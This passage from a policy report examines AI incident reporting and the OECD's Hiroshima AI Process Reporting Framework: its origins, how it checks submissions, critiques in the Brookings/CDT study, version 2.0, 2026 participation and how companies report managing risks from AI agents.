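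Experience in other industries supports the plan. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine safety-critical sectors in the United States and found that eight had reporting systems besides independent databases. In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others report through separate channels. One study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife estimated that 91% reached the regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

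Wei and Heim also point to a difficulty for the OECD's framework, which is meant to serve both voluntary and mandatory schemes. A system designed for learning needs people to admit mistakes, but they are less likely to admit them if the report can lead to a fine. Few systems serve both purposes, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate ones. The OECD's 29 items could give those systems a common format, but each government would still have to decide who must report, how soon, and what happens to those who do not.

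## How companies report under the G7 Hiroshima process

AIM records a failure only after journalists have reported it. The OECD also asks companies what they do to prevent failures, using a voluntary questionnaire called the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, and publishes their answers in full.

### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October its leaders agreed the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which lists 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, summarises the actions. Developers should identify risks, look for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly on their systems, share information, adopt risk management policies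 and invest in security. They should also help people recognise AI-generated content, do safety research, apply AI to global challenges, support technical standards and put safeguards on the data they use.

The code included no way to check whether organisations followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento called for tools to monitor its voluntary application and gave the task to the OECD. Businesses, academics and civil society groups contributed to a draft questionnaire, which the OECD tested with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September. Participants included AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI, according to the Italian G7 presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). The OECD then compared the draft with other reporting schemes to reduce duplication,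 and built an online form. The framework opened on 7 February 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris.

Perset's role is clearest in the first round of reports. The OECD credits her, Audrey Plonk and Sara Fialho Esposito with *A milestone in international AI transparency*, the April 2025 post that announced the first reports. She and Fialho Esposito also wrote the OECD's main analysis of those reports. As acting head of the Division at the time, she probably managed the staff who ran the pilot and prepared the launch, although the public record does not show who drafted the questions.

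Perset is less visible in the second version of the framework, which the OECD launched in May 2026. The draft agenda for a presentation that June, *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists Plonk, an OECD deputy director, as introducing the new version and does not mention Perset. Rendtorff-Smith now heads the division that runs the scheme and has written the first analyses of the 2026 reports with two colleagues, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo. Perset moderated a session on open-source tools for trustworthy AI at India's AI summit in February 2026.

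### What happens to a submission

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report if it is based in an OECD or GPAI member country, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. The OECD interprets "advanced" broadly. For example, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported in both years. Chinese developers are not eligible because China meets none of these conditions.

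The questions cover seven themes:

1. Risk identification and evaluation: how the organisation tests its systems and learns from incidents.
2. Risk management and information security: how it deals with security flaws and privacy breaches.
3. Transparency reporting: whether it tells users what its systems can do and where they fall short.
4. Organisational governance and incident management: who is responsible for risk, and what the organisation tells the public about it.
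5. Content authentication and provenance: how people can tell that AI produced something.
6. Research and investment: what it does to make AI safer and reduce harm to society.
7. Advancing human and global interests: how it tries to spread the benefits of AI and help users understand it.

The organisation must answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but does not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD issued these rules for the pilot of version 2.0 and still had them online in June 2026, after the launch. By the end of November, it was publishing version 2.0 reports with a notice that it does not "review, screen, verify,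 or redact" their content beforehand.

Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire may have their names and logos shown on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can delist an organisation that acts inconsistently with its report or knowingly gives false information, but has few powers beyond that. The secretariat does not look for such cases, so a journalist, regulator or whistleblower would probably have to find them first. OpenAI's latest report went online on 2 October 2026, eight days after Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare portal breach, and the rules did not require the OECD to compare the two.

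The OECD can also delist organisations that go more than a year without reporting. By 30 November 2026, nine of the 25 that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had passed that limit without reporting again. Their old reports remained online, but the penalty applies only to the brand listing, not to the archive. The pilot rules require a yearly report, but the OECD (2026) launch announcement only invites one.

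### The first round

The first questionnaire had 39 questions, most of them open-ended. The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025 and had published 25 in total by the end of the year. Perset and Fialho Esposito based their September 2025 analysis on the 20 reports available at the time. The OECD's later statements that the analysis covered all 25 are wrong, because Amazon and four others reported only after it came out.

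They found the most advanced practices at the largest technology firms, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole. Many organisations used red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Other common measures included filtering training data, moderating outputs and releasing systems in stages. A few organisations were looking at security problems that might come with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks).

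Most of the weaker areas involved informing outsiders. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few beyond some large firms had tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content. Companies serving consumers often published documents on their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public rarely sees. Plonk and Perset also noted in *G7 AI transparency reporting* that organisations worked more with governments and universities than with civil society.

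The analysis relies on what 20 voluntary participants wrote about themselves, and companies with poor practices had good reason not to take part. It therefore cannot establish the claim in the OECD's (2025) press release about it that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, though that may well be true. The analysis is better evidence of which precautions developers consider normal, or at least worth advertising.

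Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. The first objection is serious, because if a company that admits to a gap scores lower than one that hides it, the next round of reports will contain fewer admissions. But without comparison, a company with good safeguards gets little credit for them, and one with weak safeguards loses nothing by being vague.

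### What the Brookings study found

The most thorough outside assessment came in January 2026 from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025. They also surveyed people who work on AI (110 responses) and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives and staff at major AI companies. Unlike earlier researchers, they sought out organisations that had chosen not to report and people who knew little about the scheme.

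The reports were very hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and length had little to do with how advanced a company's AI was. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI and 10 for Anthropic in an appendix. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A reader comparing how carefully two companies tested their models might therefore find that only one had described any. Some organisations also wrote as developers and others as deployers.

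The wording of the questions contributed to the problem, because many asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but gave few details of how they kept personal information out of training data or a chatbot's answers. Most companies did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. They described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test results.

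Some of the best-known developers relied heavily on links to safety policies and other documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the most capacity to provide it. This may be innocent, since a company that has already written a long safety document has little reason to write another. But the company can edit a linked page at any time, so later readers may not see the version its report relied on.

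The study was more positive about what reporting does inside organisations. Reporting can oblige staff to establish who is responsible for what, gather scattered policies in one place and notice gaps. Participants had told Perset and Fialho Esposito much the same, and some said the exercise improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This may be the framework's most useful effect on safety so far, because a company that discovers nobody has the authority to stop a risky release can fix that even if nobody reads its report. However, the evidence for this effect also comes mainly from the companies, and neither study measured whether their systems became safer.

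Brookings and the CDT are independent of the OECD, but some of the study's ten authors had ties to the organisation or the industry. Elham Tabassi had co-chaired the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, and Karen Kornbluh is a former US ambassador to the OECD. Joshua Meltzer had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all give Brookings unrestricted donations. These ties don't seem to have softened the criticism much. The survey is a weaker part of the study, because respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. About half of them knew of the framework but not its details, and awareness across the wider industry is probably lower.

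### Version 2.0

In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand. The OECD tested a new version with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May 2026, under France's G7 presidency.

Version 2.0 keeps the seven themes but adds tick-box answers to several questions, alongside space for an explanation. Readers can now count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one applies it. The new form also distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that deploy them, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. In the first round, TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Other changes include questions about AI agents, a simpler format for small firms and links to the OECD's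 catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

Within months, the OECD addressed two of the main criticisms from Bogen and colleagues, who had asked for a mixture of structured and open questions and for guidance suited to different roles. It did less to make the answers reliable. Bogen and colleagues had also recommended that companies include measurements, separate existing from planned practices and disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, but none of these is among the main changes the OECD announced. Tick boxes may even make the reports look more reliable than they are. If 25 organisations tick "red teaming", the total doesn't show whether each spent an afternoon or several months on it.

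Eligibility to report has widened more by type of organisation than by country. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process through its Friends Group but whose organisations could not report. The OECD's announcement does not mention these countries.

Companies that operate in Europe may already have done much of the work. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Ségerie and Salter, reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partially, or about 46% of all the questions. A company can therefore reuse evidence it has prepared for European regulators, and the Hiroshima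 report makes some of it public. A company with no such legal obligations has to do more work for the same modest benefit. This is one reason CAIDP wants the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, though it welcomed the reports.

### Who reported in 2026

Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations submitted reports under version 2.0, and the OECD published all of them on 2 October. Sixteen had also taken part in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and, apparently, Google. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, joined for the first time. Most of the other newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the advertising company Criteo, build or use AI applications. Four more organisations had reported by the end of November.

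| Country | Reports, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | 9 |
| Japan | 7 |
| United States | 6 |
| Canada | 4 |
| Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania, South Korea | 1 each |

No French organisation had reported in 2025. The increase coincided with France's G7 presidency. Similarly, Japan, which started the process, had supplied more first-round reports than any other country. Government encouragement evidently helps, but it has limits. At the launch, the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. Fewer than half had done so by 30 November, even though the OECD had originally asked for reports by 1 September. The cut-off for inclusion in its next analytical report is now 15 January 2027.

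The OECD lacks current reports from a large part of the industry, and this gap matters more than the total. Chinese companies are excluded, and Meta and xAI have never reported. Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, and Amazon both pledged in May 2026 to report, but neither had done so by the end of November. Amazon's only report dates from October 2025. Companies that don't report face no penalty and don't have to explain why.

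### How companies manage the risks of AI agents

The 2026 reports contain the OECD's first comparable figures on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often by using other software. Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Russo and Choi. Some have a few internal research agents, while at least one has put agent features into thousands of product releases.

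| Practice reported | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific ways to identify risks from agents | 20 |
| Agents covered in risk management across the system's lifecycle | 16 |
| Risk assessment of the whole system, not only the model | 8 |

Assessing the whole system means examining the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can access, the other systems it connects to and the work people give it. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has a company's passwords. In the Medicare case, an agent with internet access, missing safeguards and a flaw in someone else's server combined to cause the harm. A test of the model alone could easily have missed this. An organisation's size is not the main obstacle to assessing the whole system, since one of the eight that do so has fewer than ten employees. It checks what each AI tool can reach and "what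 it could do without human action".

The low figure is worrying, but it does not prove that the other 18 ignore the wider system. Some may assess it without describing it. A company with two research agents also has less to examine than one whose agents handle customers' money, but the OECD's figures count both equally. Still, version 2.0 includes direct questions about agents, so an omission is harder to excuse than in 2025, when companies could decide whether to raise the subject.
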